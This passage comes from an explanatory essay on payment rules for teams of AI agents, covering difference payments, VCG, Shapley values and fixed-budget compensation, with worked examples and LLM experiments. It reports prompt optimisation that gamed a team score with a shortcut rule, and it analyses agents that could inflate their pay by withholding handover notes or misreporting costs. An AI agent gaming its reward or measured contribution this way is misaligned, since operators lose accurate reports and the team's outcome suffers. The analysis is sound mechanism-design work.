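| Payment rule | Effort of each agent | Joint outcome | Total cost | Left after costs |
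|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Difference payment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that this problem, which he called moral hazard in teams, extends beyond equal splits. If effort is hidden and the payments must add up to the outcome, no rule for sharing the outcome will in general produce efficient effort (summarised in Malenfant 2026, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*). In this example, each owner chooses an effort of 1 only if it receives all of any extra outcome, so two owners would together need to be paid 2 for every extra 1 they produce.

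A payer can get around this with penalties, for example by splitting the outcome if it reaches 2 and paying nothing if it falls short. An owner who expects the other agent to exert an effort of 1 would choose the same effort, earning 1 at a cost of 1/2. But an owner who expects the other agent to do nothing would have to spend 2 to earn 1, so it is also an equilibrium for both agents to do nothing.

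The difference payment escapes Holmström's result by using more information. An outcome of 2 could come from two efforts of 1, or from one agent's effort of 2 while the other did nothing, and the payer has to be able to tell these cases apart. An estimate that is right on average at every level of effort is enough if the owner cares about average income. (The two payments here add up to exactly the joint outcome, which happens only because the efforts simply add.)

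### Why not just order the right action?

A payer that can calculate what each agent added could perhaps skip the payments and tell each agent what to do. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) makes a similar point about Wolpert and Tumer's original setting, where the agents have no private information and an economist would see no incentive problem to solve.

The objection is correct for an operator that owns its agents and knows their costs. Such an operator should configure the agents as it likes and use difference rewards only if they help with training.

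Ordering a fixed effort fails when the owner knows something the payer doesn't. Suppose agent 1's owner has cheap hardware, so that its cost is e_1²/4 instead of e_1²/2. The payer can measure what the agent produced but doesn't know this cost. If the payer orders an effort of 1, the agent adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 after costs. Under a difference payment, the owner chooses an effort of 2 and the agent adds 2 − 1 = 1. If the hardware is expensive and the cost is e_1², an effort of 1 adds nothing after costs, while under a difference payment the owner chooses 1/2 and the agent adds 0.25. In both cases, the payer doesn't need to know the cost or the best action in advance. For example, a client can often test code that it couldn't have written.

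A payer who knows the costs can get the same work for much less. In the team contracts that Dütting and colleagues describe, each agent receives a share of the outcome's value equal to its cost divided by its marginal contribution. Suppose the software job is worth 100 if it succeeds, and that it always succeeds with A and C but only 60% of the time with A alone. A costs 20 and adds 100, so its share is 20%. C costs 10 and adds 40, so its share is 25%. The client pays 45 in total, compared with 140 for difference payments with absence as the default. If C added only 20, its share would have to be 50%, because the job would usually succeed, and C would be paid, even if C did nothing. But the client can only set these shares correctly if it knows the costs. If A really costs 25, its owner will refuse a contract that pays 20.

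### Asking owners what their agents cost

The client could ask the owners for their costs, but they would have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Groves payments remove that reason.

Each owner reports a cost, and the platform picks the team S with the highest joint outcome after subtracting the reported costs. It then pays the owner of agent i

G(S) − Σ r_j − h_i

where the sum covers the reported costs, r_j, of the other agents in the team, and h_i is any amount that doesn't depend on agent i's own report. After paying its true cost, the owner keeps the joint outcome, minus everyone's costs, minus h_i. The owner can't change h_i, so it wants the platform to choose the team that is best after costs. The platform will do that if it has the owner's true cost, so honesty is the owner's best policy whatever the others report. This is the same cancellation that makes a difference reward factored,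 with the report as the action. Parkes notes that Groves payments are the only ones that always lead to the best choice and make honesty the best policy in this strong sense.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment sets h_i to the most that the others could have achieved, after costs, without agent i. Each owner's profit is then what its agent adds compared with an outcome in which the others have adjusted to its absence. Among the Groves payments that leave no honest owner worse off than if it had stayed away, VCG payments cost the platform the least on average.

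In the software example, hiring A and C leaves 70 after costs, as does hiring B and C. Suppose the platform chooses A and C. Without A, it would have hired B instead and still had 70, so A's owner receives 100 − 10 − 70 = 20, which equals A's cost. Without C, the platform's best option is one coder working alone, which leaves 40, so C's owner receives 100 − 20 − 40 = 40.

| Agent | Cost | Difference payment, others held fixed | VCG payment | Profit under VCG |
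|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Only A's payment changes. A appears to add 100 when the rest of the team is held fixed, but adds nothing if the platform can choose a new team, because B would replace A. If B cost 30, the VCG payment to A's owner would be 30, because hiring A would save the platform the cost of B.

Holding the others fixed also gives owners a reason to lie. Suppose A's true cost is 50 and B's is still 20. If the platform pays whichever coder it hires the full 100, A's owner can report a cost of 10, win the job and make a profit of 50, even though B could have done the same work for 30 less. The cancellation fails because the comparison takes the team as given, while A's report determines who is on it. Under VCG, A's owner would lose 30 by telling the same lie, because the payment would be only 20.

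VCG payments are usually calculated from a forecast of each team's outcome, so they don't reward effort that the platform can't observe. The platform can fix this by using the actual outcome in the first term. If A's code is sloppy and the tested software is worth only 80, the payment to A's owner drops from 20 to 0.

### A payment that is easier to learn from

An owner may have to learn from experience that honesty is best. Parkes therefore combined VCG with the wonderful life utility, another name for the difference reward. Under the hybrid, called VCG-WLU or Groves-WLU, the platform calculates what would have happened if agent i had been average, rather than what would have happened without agent i. As in training, an average default tends to remove more of the noise from the other agents.

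Parkes tested the hybrid in simulated auctions for a single item. Each bidder had a private value between 0 and 1 and learned by trial and error which of six multiples of that value to bid. With five bidders, the hybrid led to slightly more honest bids than VCG early in learning, and with three bidders it was clearly better. The hybrid also did better in a version of the El Farol bar problem in which each player's tolerance for crowds was private. Groves payments with h_i set to zero, which work like a shared reward, did worst throughout.

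However, an honest owner can lose money under the hybrid. Suppose three bidders value the item at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average value is 0.5. In an ordinary VCG auction, the first bidder wins, pays 0.3 and gains 0.1. Under the hybrid, the first bidder pays 0.5 for an item it values at 0.4, and each loser pays 0.1 and gets nothing. On average, gains offset these losses for an owner who signs up before learning its value. But an owner who already knows that its value is below average, or that its costs are above average, has good reason not to join.

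### Two objections to VCG

VCG requires the platform to find the best team, and then the best team with each member excluded in turn. With 20 candidates there are about a million possible teams, and the platform would need a forecast for each. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes the same obstacle in a different setting, where several advertisers influence a chatbot's reply. It rules out VCG because finding the exact optimum is intractable, and truthful reporting may no longer be the best strategy if the platform uses an approximate one.

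The software example shows why. Suppose C costs 30, and the platform saves time by hiring the two agents with the lowest reported costs. If everyone is honest, it hires A and B, and 20 is left after costs. If C's owner reports 15, the platform hires C and one coder, and the outcome is 100. C's owner receives 60, which is 100 minus the coder's cost of 20 and the 20 that would be left without C. After paying C's actual cost, the owner makes 30 by lying. This lie happens to improve the team, but the platform can no longer rely on owners' reports once they start adjusting them to influence whom it hires.

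The other objection is specific to language models. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that VCG fails for them because the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo offers a proof that, for some choice of prompts, an agent does better by misreporting its preferences.

The proof fails because its payment rule has the wrong sign. VCG charges an agent for the harm that its participation does to everyone else. Guo's rule reverses the subtraction, so an agent pays more when the others do well. Suppose an agent values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 4, while the others together value X at 8 and Y at 0. If the agent reports honestly, the platform chooses X, which is worth 18 in total. If the agent instead reports the values it would have had under a different prompt, 0 for X and 20 for Y, the platform chooses Y. The agent then loses 6 in value under either payment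 rule. Guo's rule also cuts its charge by 8, so it gains 2 overall by lying. The correct rule raises its charge by 8, so it loses 14 overall. This loss equals the drop in total value from X to Y, which can't be negative if the platform picks the best plan for the values it receives.

A prompt could still lose A's owner a profitable job by leading A to report a cost of 35 when the real cost is 20. But the owner's costs are the same under every prompt, so honest reporting remains the best policy, and the agent has failed to follow it. If an agent had no owner and its preferences really did change with the prompt, it would be unclear which preferences the platform should satisfy. In Guo's own measurements of four older models, prompts reversed a preference only 1.5% to 3.1% of the time, while other departures from the best strategy occurred 11% to 19% of the time.

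Honest bidding has to be tested separately for each model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid VCG auction with three bidders. The winner, whose true value was 90, bid exactly that in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The item still went to the right bidder every time, because the smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and the next-highest value was 65. In a closer auction, such errors could change who wins. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers rules that match participants to places instead of selling items, also reports that models tend to be truthful when honesty is the best policy, and that the strength of this tendency depends on the model and the prompt. It adds that simpler rules may be more robust.

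### Do models work harder for a bigger share?

Malenfant tested hidden effort directly with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each of two agents chooses an option in its own case, where one of the attractive-looking options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and to do so it must pay a query cost and give up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning.

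In the cleanest version of the experiment, a script controlled the partner, so that a query guaranteed the team's success and skipping it guaranteed failure. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. With a query cost of k, querying therefore changed the model's own payoff by

α − 0.35 − k

At a query cost k of 0.10, a model that cares only about its own payoff should query if its share α is above 45%. The team gains from the query whenever k is below 0.65. A difference payment would give the model the full value of success (α = 1), so the model would also gain from querying whenever k is below 0.65.

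Malenfant varied the share and the query cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted share:

| Model | Average error in the switching point | Queried just below it | Queried at it | Queried just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

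The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost, so they had no switching point to measure. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. Opus switched sharply near the boundary but still queried in 46.3% of such decisions. Every model identified the option with the higher payoff at least 99.7% of the time, so arithmetic errors don't explain these choices. In some written explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and said they were protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice.

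Such a model helps the team at its owner's expense. An owner who pays for its queries would probably change its instructions or replace it, so a platform shouldn't count on this behavior lasting.

The generosity also depended on the setting. When Malenfant let two copies of a model play the full game, Fable queried 56% of the time when queries were free and 6% when they cost 0.15. At that price, both agents would still have done better if both queried than if both worked on their own questions. Sol queried 99% of the time at 0.15 and 4% at 0.40. Fable often broke the game's format rules, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret, but a platform can't predict from one experiment how a model will respond to pay.

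### Paying for queries that change something

The same game shows how optimising for the joint outcome alone can go wrong. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score, with the team's score as the reward. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games was always the one that looked best, and the new instructions told the model to choose the second best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern, and to 0% when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one.

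Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, uses a kind of difference reward. It creates four versions of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It then replays each version once with the query and once with the best alternative action, and takes the difference between the two team scores.

Under the game's standard scoring, a team scores 0.55 when both agents query and choose correctly. If one agent answers its own question instead and its partner then picks the unsafe option, the team scores 0.20, so the query was worth 0.35. If the partner would have chosen correctly anyway, the team scores 0.775 without the query, so the query was worth −0.225. CREDIT requires an agent to query in all four versions and gives it the lowest of these differences, or zero if the lowest is negative. This is a demanding standard for training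 and would be a poor way to pay agents, because an agent gets no credit if its partner would have guessed correctly in even one version.

With instructions trained this way, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved but often failed to pass on or use what they had learned. OLMo-7B, for example, succeeded in 42% of standard games, compared with 3% after ordinary GEPA.

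Opus queried every time, but its queries improved the team's score in 100% of the standard games, 25% of the games with no pattern and none of the games in which the worst-looking option was unsafe. In that last group, an agent that picks the best-looking option is already right. A platform that paid Opus's owner per query would pay the same in all three cases, while one that used difference payments would pay nothing in the third.

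### Letting agents buy and sell the work

A platform can also let agents trade instead of calculating counterfactual outcomes. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) builds a market in which an agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and auctions the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward. Each agent's profit is what it receives minus the price it paid and the cost of its work.

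In the software example, suppose a second tester costs 12. Tested software is worth 100, so the rival tester would pay up to 88 for the code, and C needs to bid only slightly more. A and B know that code sells for about 88 and costs 20 to write, so each bids up to 68 for the right to write it. The winning coder pays 68 and receives 88, leaving 20 to cover its cost. C pays 88 and receives 100, leaving 12. VCG would also pay these two agents 20 and 12, but here the rivals' bids set the payments instead of a counterfactual calculation.

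Without the second tester, the two methods lead to different payments. VCG would still pay the coder 20, and C would get 40. In the auction, C is the only buyer and can offer almost nothing for the code, so neither coder has a reason to write it. Gemp and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated chain of translators with one agent for each language pair. Buyers offered almost nothing, the agents before them in the chain went bankrupt, and the loss of those agents left even more buyers without competition.

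They compared three pricing rules:

- **First price.** The buyer pays its own bid, and the seller receives it.
- **Second price.** The buyer pays the second-highest bid but the seller receives the highest, and the platform covers the gap.
- **Credit-conserving Vickrey.** The buyer pays the second-highest bid, and the seller receives that amount.

With a single buyer, the second price is zero. The second-price rule kept the chain of translators going, but only because the platform paid sellers as much as $0.88 per sale on tasks worth $1. The chain collapsed under the other two rules, which paid no subsidy. Once each language pair had several competing translators with slightly different costs, all three rules worked. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their other tests. Under this rule, an agent that bids its true value makes no profit, so each agent has to learn how far below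 that value to bid. Gemp and colleagues trained a small separate network to do this for each agent, because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly.

On a research task where agents had access to different document collections, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly at a cost of 0.10 cents per question. A single agent running the same small model got 48.4% for 0.03 cents, and one running a much larger model got 78.8% for 1.06 cents. When a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm replaced the paper's preferred bidding method, the market's score fell to 40.0%, below that of the single small agent. On competition mathematics, a market that bought extra rounds of revision only when an agent bid enough for them scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for an orchestrator that was prompted to decide when to buy them.

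These markets handle only tasks that pass from one agent to the next, so they can't price the work of two agents whose results a third has to combine. They still rely on a central model to score how relevant each agent is to the current state of the task. On the research task, that model accounted for nearly half of the cost.

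## Redundant and complementary agents, and the payer's budget

Difference payments can cost a client more than the work is worth. If A and C produce the software, the client owes their owners 140 for an outcome worth 100. If B joins them, the outcome stays the same and the bill falls to 40.

| Team | Joint outcome | Owed to A | Owed to B | Owed to C | Total owed | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
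| A | 60 | 60 | – | – | 60 | 0 |
| A and B | 60 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 60 |
| A and C | 100 | 100 | – | 40 | 140 | −40 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The total of the difference payments depends on how the agents' contributions overlap. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) sets out the standard classes of value function. A value function is additive if an agent adds the same amount whoever else is present, submodular if an agent adds less as the team grows, and supermodular if it adds more. Difference payments add up to exactly the joint outcome when values are additive, at most the joint outcome when they are submodular, and at least the joint outcome when they are supermodular.

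If ten agents are all essential to an outcome worth 100, removing any one of them reduces that value to 0, so the client owes each owner 100, or 1,000 in all. If any one of the ten could do the whole job alone, the client owes nothing.

The software example mixes substitutes and complements, so it doesn't fit any of these classes. A adds 60 to an empty team and nothing to a team that already has B, so the two coders are substitutes. But A adds 100 to a team that has only C, so a coder and the tester are complements. Many real teams probably contain both relationships, and then an operator can't tell in advance whether the payments will exceed the outcome.

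### What a spare agent is worth

Paying B's owner nothing rightly keeps B out of a team that already has A. But it also means the client pays nothing for the code when both coders work.

This gives the client an incentive to waste money. Suppose it has hired A and C and owes 140. It could offer B's owner a flat 20 to run B as well, which would reduce A's difference payment from 100 to 0. The client's bill would fall to 60, even though B costs 20 to run and adds nothing to the outcome. If A's owner expects this, it won't run A. The contract therefore has to fix the team in advance, or at least specify which agents count as present when the client calculates the counterfactual outcome.

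A spare agent can also be worth having in case another one fails. Suppose each coder independently fails on 30% of jobs, and the client gets nothing if there is no working code. With A and C, the expected outcome is 70, which leaves 40 after costs. Adding B raises the expected outcome to 91, which leaves 41, because B now adds 21 and costs 20.

Difference payments cover this insurance on average, as long as the client calculates them job by job and includes the jobs where something failed. B earns nothing when A's code works, and 100 in the 21% of jobs where A fails and B doesn't. But if the client measures B's contribution only on jobs where A's code worked, it will conclude that B is worthless.

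Rare failures are harder to handle. If A failed once in 1,000 jobs and each failure cost the client 50,000, a reliable backup would be worth 50 per job. Its owner would wait 1,000 jobs, on average, for the first payment, and a client that estimated the backup's contribution from 200 test runs would probably see no failures. A flat fee for being available would suit the backup better, but the client would have to estimate the failure rate some other way. The client would also have to check that the agents fail independently, because two coders that run on the same model may fail on the same jobs, which would make the second worth much less.

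### Charging agents to take part

The client can recover some of its money by charging each owner a fixed fee to join. The owner then receives D_i minus the fee. The fee doesn't depend on what the agent does after joining, so it doesn't change the incentive to do good work.

Suppose the client charges a fee of 35 for a coder and 25 for C. The client still owes the owners of A and C 140 for an outcome of 100, but the 60 it collects in fees turns its loss of 40 into a gain of 20. A's owner makes 100 − 20 − 35 = 45 and C's owner makes 40 − 10 − 25 = 5. B's owner would lose 55 by joining, so B stays out.

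The client might want to charge more. Before fees, A's owner makes 80 and C's owner makes 30, so in principle the client could collect nearly 110 and keep almost the whole 70 that the team produces after costs. But high fees can stop the team from forming:

| Fee for a coder | Fee for C | Left for the client | Profit for A's owner | Profit for C's owner | A's profit if nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
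| 0 | 0 | −40 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| 35 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 25 | 60 | 5 | 5 | −35 |

A coder working alone produces an outcome of 60 and costs 20 to run, so its owner will join an empty team only if the fee is below 40. At a fee of 35, A's owner joins whatever it expects C's owner to do, and C's owner then has a reason to follow. At a fee of 75, A's owner makes money only if C joins, and C's owner makes money only if a coder joins. Nobody joining is then an equilibrium, even though both owners would profit from working together. The client could reduce the risk of this outcome by making the contracts take effect only once both owners have signed.

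To set fees, the payer also needs to know something about costs. If running A cost 70, A would still add 30 after costs, but its owner would lose 5 after paying a fee of 35 and so would not take part. The payer can also reduce the bill without fees by changing the rule in other ways, such as comparing A with a substitute or using VCG payments, which total 60 for this team.

### Dividing the outcome exactly

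The Shapley value avoids the budget problem by design, because the payments always add up to the joint outcome. In the software example, it averages each agent's contribution over six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
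| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 36.67 | 36.67 | 26.67 |

Both coders now receive something for the code, and the client pays exactly 100. But B's owner makes a profit of 16.67 by joining a team that doesn't need B. The profit under an equal split would be 13.33, so the Shapley value gives B's owner even more reason to join. When B joins, the payment to A's owner drops from 80 to 36.67. The payment to C's owner rises from 20 to 26.67, so C's owner has no reason to object to the extra coder.

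Some platforms may accept that cost because paying every useful contributor looks fair. Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, estimates Shapley values to decide what publishers receive when agents use their work.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, describe the trade-off between marginal contributions and Shapley values. Calculating an agent's marginal contribution takes only two evaluations of the value function, but the contributions don't always add up to the value of the joint outcome. Shapley values do, but calculating them exactly often requires the value of every possible group of agents.

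Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also proved that there are few alternatives to these two options. They studied agents that choose among resources, where each resource has its own value function and its users share the value it produces. Any sharing rule that guarantees an equilibrium, whatever actions are open to the agents, is equivalent to a weighted form of the Shapley value, though possibly calculated from a different value function. If the payments must also add up to the outcome, the rule must use the real value function.

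### Why an agent has no fixed price

Ben-Gal and Tong proved that a platform can measure an agent's contribution once and use that figure for every team only when agents don't interact, meaning that the value function is additive. Suppose each agent has one number, and the numbers of any group's members must add up to that group's value. An agent working alone is also a group, so its number must equal what it produces alone, which is 60 for A, 60 for B and 0 for C. But these numbers add up to 120 for the two coders, A and B, who produce 60 together, and to 60 for A and C, who produce 100.

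An agent's contribution can instead depend on which agents are already on the team. Ben-Gal and Tong showed that if contributions must add up to the group's value for every order in which agents join, the only way to define them is as marginal contributions. A therefore contributes 60 to an empty team, 100 to a team of only C, and 0 to any team that includes B. A difference reward is one of these marginal contributions, and a Shapley value is an average of several.

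So a client who sees that A "contributes 60 per job" can't tell what A would add to another team. A platform that sets prices from past contributions would have to record which team each figure came from, and still estimate what A would add to teams A has never joined.

### Sharing out responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation have met the same problem with redundant causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so a simple counterfactual test finds that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is

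1/(k + 1)

In an 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change before any one voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters is decisive and has a degree of 1.

In the software example, this gives the coders some credit. If all three agents work and the result to explain is that the software is worth 100, C has a degree of 1, because removing C alone would change the result. A and B each have a degree of 1/2, because one of them would have to stop before the other became essential. These degrees add up to 2, not 1, so the client would have to rescale them. Dividing the 100 in proportion would give each coder's owner 25 and C's owner 50. B's owner would again join, for a profit of 5.

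The degrees also depend on how the result is phrased. If the result is that the software is worth at least 60, C's degree is 0, because untested code would have been enough. The 2014 paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k sometimes fits people's intuitions better. Each voter's responsibility in the 11–0 election would then be 1/32. If payments were based on these degrees, the choice of formula would change what agents earn.

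*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises another objection. It translates the degree into one divided by the size of the smallest responsible group that an agent belongs to. In its main example, one responsible group is players 1 and 3, and the other is players 2 and 3. All three players therefore have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. The Shapley value counts every group. For a task that needs player 3 and either of the others, it gives player 3 two thirds of the credit and the others a sixth each.

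Chockler and Halpern's analysis does suggest a way to treat the two coders differently. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If the causal model includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle shattering and Billy's is not, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Similarly, if C tests A's code and ignores B's, A caused the outcome and B did not. A client could then pay A and not B. But the payment would depend on whose code C picks, so the coders' owners would have a reason to compete for selection, as they would under winner-take-all.

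The degree of responsibility may be more useful for checking a team than for paying it. Chockler and Halpern point out that it measures fault tolerance. If any one of three components can satisfy a requirement alone, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. If an agent has a degree of 1, an operator could treat that as a warning that the team has no backup for it.

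### Paying from a fixed budget

A platform may simply have a fixed amount to spend. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study this case in work from Google Research, Carnegie Mellon and Yale. Each owner decides whether to take part, at a cost that the platform doesn't know. The platform sees who joined and pays from a budget M. It can't ask for costs or choose the team, and its payments can't be negative, which rules out entry fees. Their rule gives the owner of agent i

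p_i = M × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

where S is the set of agents that joined and v(S) is the joint outcome they produce. This is a difference payment multiplied by M/v(S).

The payments stay within the budget if v is submodular and extra agents never lower the outcome. If the agents join one at a time, the amounts they add on arrival sum to v(S). Each agent adds at least as much on arrival as it does to the complete team, because fewer others are present. The agents' contributions to the complete team therefore sum to at most v(S), and the payments sum to at most M.

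Suppose a platform has a budget of 40 to pay two data sources, X and Y. X can answer 60 of the questions from the platform's users, and Y can answer 50. They overlap on 30 questions, so together they can answer 80. Taking part costs each source's owner 12.

| Sources that join | Questions answered | Paid to X's owner | Paid to Y's owner | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | – | 42.0 |
| Y | 50 | – | 40 | 35.0 |
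| X and Y | 80 | 15 | 10 | 39.2 |

If Y is alone, X's owner gains by joining, because it receives 15 at a cost of 12. Y's owner then receives only 10 and leaves. Once X is alone, neither owner wants to change its decision.

The last column shows why this process has to stop. Anagnostides and colleagues define

Φ(S) = v(S) × Π(1 − c_i/M)

where c_i is the cost of agent i and the product runs over the agents that joined. An owner gains by joining when its payment exceeds its cost, which rearranges to

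(1 − c_i/M) × v(S with i) > v(S)

This is exactly the condition for Φ to rise. By the same algebra, Φ also rises whenever an owner gains by leaving. There are finitely many possible teams, so the owners can't keep increasing Φ forever, and wherever they stop is an equilibrium. This result holds only if every agent costs less than the whole budget. The number of steps needed to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

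The equilibrium team may not be the best one the platform could afford. Both sources together cost only 24, but the platform gets 60 answers instead of 80. Y would add 20 answers, but its owner would get 10 for them because the budget is half the total value.

### The factor of two

Anagnostides and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let λ be the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. At any equilibrium, the best team whose costs fit within the budget is worth at most

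(2 − λ)/(1 − λ)

times the team that formed. This is about 2.1 if no agent costs more than 10% of the budget, and it approaches 2 as individual costs become small. In the example λ is 0.3, so the limit is 2.43, while the actual ratio is 1.33.

If an agent's cost is a small fraction x of the budget and its owner chose not to join, the agent would have added at most about x times the current outcome. The costs of the agents in the best affordable team sum to at most the budget, so their fractions sum to at most 1. By submodularity, adding all of that team's missing agents would therefore at most roughly double the outcome.

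No other rule of this kind can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose 18 identical agents each add 1 to the outcome. Nine cost nothing to run, and the other nine each cost 10.5% of the budget. The nine that cost nothing join. If a tenth joined, a rule that treats identical agents alike could pay it at most 10% of the budget, so it stays out. Yet the nine costly agents together need only 94.5% of the budget, so a platform that knew the costs could have paid for all 18 and got twice the outcome. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to fixed rules that treat identical agents differently.

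The problem is worse when one agent may cost as much as the whole budget. A platform can then do better by choosing between two rules at random and announcing its choice before anyone joins. With probability 1/3, it gives the whole budget to whichever participant would be most valuable alone. Otherwise, it uses the marginal-contribution rule. The average value is then at least a third of the best affordable value, provided that indifferent owners do what is best for the platform.

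### When Shapley payments never settle

With the two data sources, Shapley payments would do better. They would divide the whole 40, giving 22.50 to X's owner and 17.50 to Y's, and both would stay. But Anagnostides and colleagues found a four-agent case that has no equilibrium under Shapley payments.

Scaled to a budget of 60, one version has costs of 15, 10, 12 and 20 for agents 1 to 4. Agent 3 always gains by taking part. The others keep changing their minds:

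| Current team | Next change | Payment if that agent takes part | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Agent 2 joins | 10.38 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 1 leaves | 14.62 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 4 joins | 20.50 | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Agent 2 leaves | 9.50 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 1 joins | 15.38 | 15 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Agent 4 leaves | 19.62 | 20 |

The last change restores the first team, and the cycle starts again. Under the marginal-contribution rule, the same four agents settle on a team of either agents 1 and 3 or agents 2 and 3.

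This is consistent with the result that Shapley values guarantee an equilibrium, because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied agents that share the value they create and have no private costs. Here, the agents divide a fixed budget, so an agent that joins can change the others' shares even if the total value stays the same.

The cycle may matter little in practice. No owner gains more than 0.50 by switching, so a small cost of joining or leaving would stop it. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that a platform can do well without an equilibrium. Suppose each owner learns from experience until, on average, it would do no better by always joining or always staying out. If individual costs are small, the average outcome is worth at least about half the best value the budget allows under either rule.

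### Harmful and complementary agents

These guarantees depend on the value function. If some agents can lower the outcome, a platform that never charges anyone may be unable to keep them away. Suppose agent a alone produces an outcome of 1, agent b alone produces 0, and the two together produce 0 because b ruins a's work. If running b is free, its owner loses nothing by joining, whatever the payment rule. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with an outcome of 0 then always exists. The platform needs some way to exclude b, such as screening or an entry fee.

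Even without harmful agents, the guarantee fails for XOS functions, a broader class in which a team's value is the highest of several additive scores. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a case in which one hidden team is worth far more than any other affordable team, but testing a manageable number of teams almost never reveals it. With n agents, no payment rule based on such tests can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best value, even if the platform knows every cost.

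The rule fails more simply with complementary agents, because their payments add up to more than the budget. When A and C work together, A's contribution is 100/100 of the outcome and C's is 40/100, so the payer would owe 1.4 times the budget. With ten essential agents, the payer would owe ten times the budget.

A client with 100 to spend could set M at 71.4, which would pay A's owner 71.4 and C's owner 28.6. Both would still join, and B would still stay out. But the client can choose this number only if it knows how far the payments might exceed M, which depends on which team forms.

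Dividing by the total value also removes A's incentive to write good code. If sloppy code from A lowers the value of the tested software from 100 to 80, A's ordinary difference payment falls by 20. Under the budget rule, A's share is 80/80 instead of 100/100, so its payment doesn't change. The rule was designed for owners who decide only whether to take part.

When owners can also choose how much to do, the guarantees are much weaker. For a single agent that can perform any combination of tasks, Anagnostides and colleagues propose paying the whole budget if the outcome passes a threshold that the platform draws at random and announces in advance. With 1,000 tasks, each affordable on its own, this scheme guarantees an average of at least 1/22 of the best affordable value, again provided that an indifferent owner does what is best for the platform.

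## Ways to raise measured contribution without improving the outcome

A difference payment is the joint outcome minus the counterfactual outcome, so an agent earns more if it raises the first or lowers the second. An agent that acts only once can't affect the counterfactual outcome, because the default replaces everything it did. An agent that acts over several steps can, because its early actions may change how well the team would later manage without it.

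Suppose A works on the software in two stages. The operator measures A's contribution by going back to the midpoint and letting a cheaper model finish the job. The substitute produces software worth 70 if A has left handover notes, but only 40 if it hasn't. A doesn't need the notes, so the actual outcome is 100 either way.

| | Joint outcome | Outcome with the substitute | A's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
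| A writes notes | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| A withholds notes | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A's owner would prefer to withhold the notes even if that somewhat lowered the joint outcome. If the notes helped C test more thoroughly and raised the outcome to 110, while the substitute still reached 70, A would earn only 40 for writing them. Withholding the notes increases A's reward whenever it lowers the counterfactual outcome by more than it lowers the joint outcome.

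The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. An owner who tries several prompts and keeps the one that earns the most could end up with an agent that writes no notes.

This example and most of those below are deduced from the payment rule alone. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents manipulate difference payments. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents withheld information, exaggerated and kept prices high, but they were under competitive pressure or earned nothing from the behaviour.

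### Replacing the agent from its first step

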